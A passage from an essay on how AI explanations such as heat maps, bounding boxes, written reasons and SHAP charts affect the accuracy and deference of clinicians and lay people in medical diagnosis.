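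Expertise probably explains part of the difference between these results. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border and disagree, while a lay person has little other information to judge by. Lay participants who deferred to the AI had also been less accurate without it (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest), so those who most needed help were also the most exposed to its mistakes.

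But biased predictions still misled the clinicians in Michigan, even though they were diagnosing a common emergency in hospital patients, which was much closer to their daily work than judging pregnancy length by eye. Clinicians who have experience with a disease don't necessarily have experience with heat maps. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, the benefit of boxes compared with typical X-rays also depended on expertise. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists more than typical X-rays did only if the AI reported low confidence, and helped other physicians more only if it reported high confidence.

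It also matters whether the reader can check the reason. If step-by-step reasoning includes fluid around a lung, a radiologist can look for the fluid on the scan. A heat map shows which areas of an image influenced the prediction but not which features in them mattered, so a doctor can agree that an area is suspicious because of something that played no part in the prediction. A reason that can be checked can still support a wrong conclusion. The two halves of the harmless mole may really have looked different, and someone who confirmed this would have become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

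A review of 51 studies by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, suggests that the effects on clinicians depend on the type of explanation. In several studies, explanations based on examples or medical concepts were associated with better decisions and better opinions of the AI. Explanations that assign importance to parts of the input, as heat maps do, more often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effects on decisions were less clear. The experiments above don't fully fit this pattern, since physicians did better with boxes than with typical X-rays when the advice was right. Ud Din and colleagues describe the evidence as methodologically fragile.

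The remaining difference is how often the AI was wrong. Half of the AI predictions in Michigan came from biased models, compared with a sixth of the predictions that lay people saw for moles. An explanation that only makes people follow the AI will look helpful in an experiment with few errors and harmful in one with many. It could also look helpful in a hospital for months, until the model is used on a kind of patient for whom its predictions are often wrong.

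### From images to SHAP charts

SHAP has a clear advantage over the Michigan heat maps because it names the feature. If the pneumonia model had used recorded age, a SHAP chart could have shown a long bar labelled "age 84", and clinicians would not have had to infer age from a coloured collarbone. But they might not have taken the bar as a warning. Older people do get pneumonia more often, so many doctors would have found it reasonable, and it would not have shown that the model relied on age and ignored the lungs.

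Doctors can confirm that the patient is 84 or that the lactate result is high, just as a radiologist can confirm that there is something inside a box. This doesn't show that the model was right to predict a high risk from these findings. SHAP explanations can therefore mislead in the same way as in the mole example, where a true observation lent support to a false diagnosis.

The results for written reasons apply less directly to SHAP. GPT-4V could write reasons for any diagnosis it was given, whereas SHAP values have to add up to the model's output. A SHAP bar chart also lacks the fluent prose of a written explanation. But these differences offer less protection if software turns the chart into prose, as Boulanger's cardiac monitoring system does with its most important features. A language model asked to write such a summary could add medical reasons that are not in the SHAP values, and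 the doctor would have trouble telling which parts came from the prediction model.

The sizes of these effects can't be assumed to hold for SHAP. A doctor looking at an X-ray can form an independent opinion from the same image the AI used, but a patient's record doesn't directly show the risk of death in intensive care. The image experiments can't show whether doctors would defer more to a SHAP chart for that reason, or give it less weight because they can also examine the patient.
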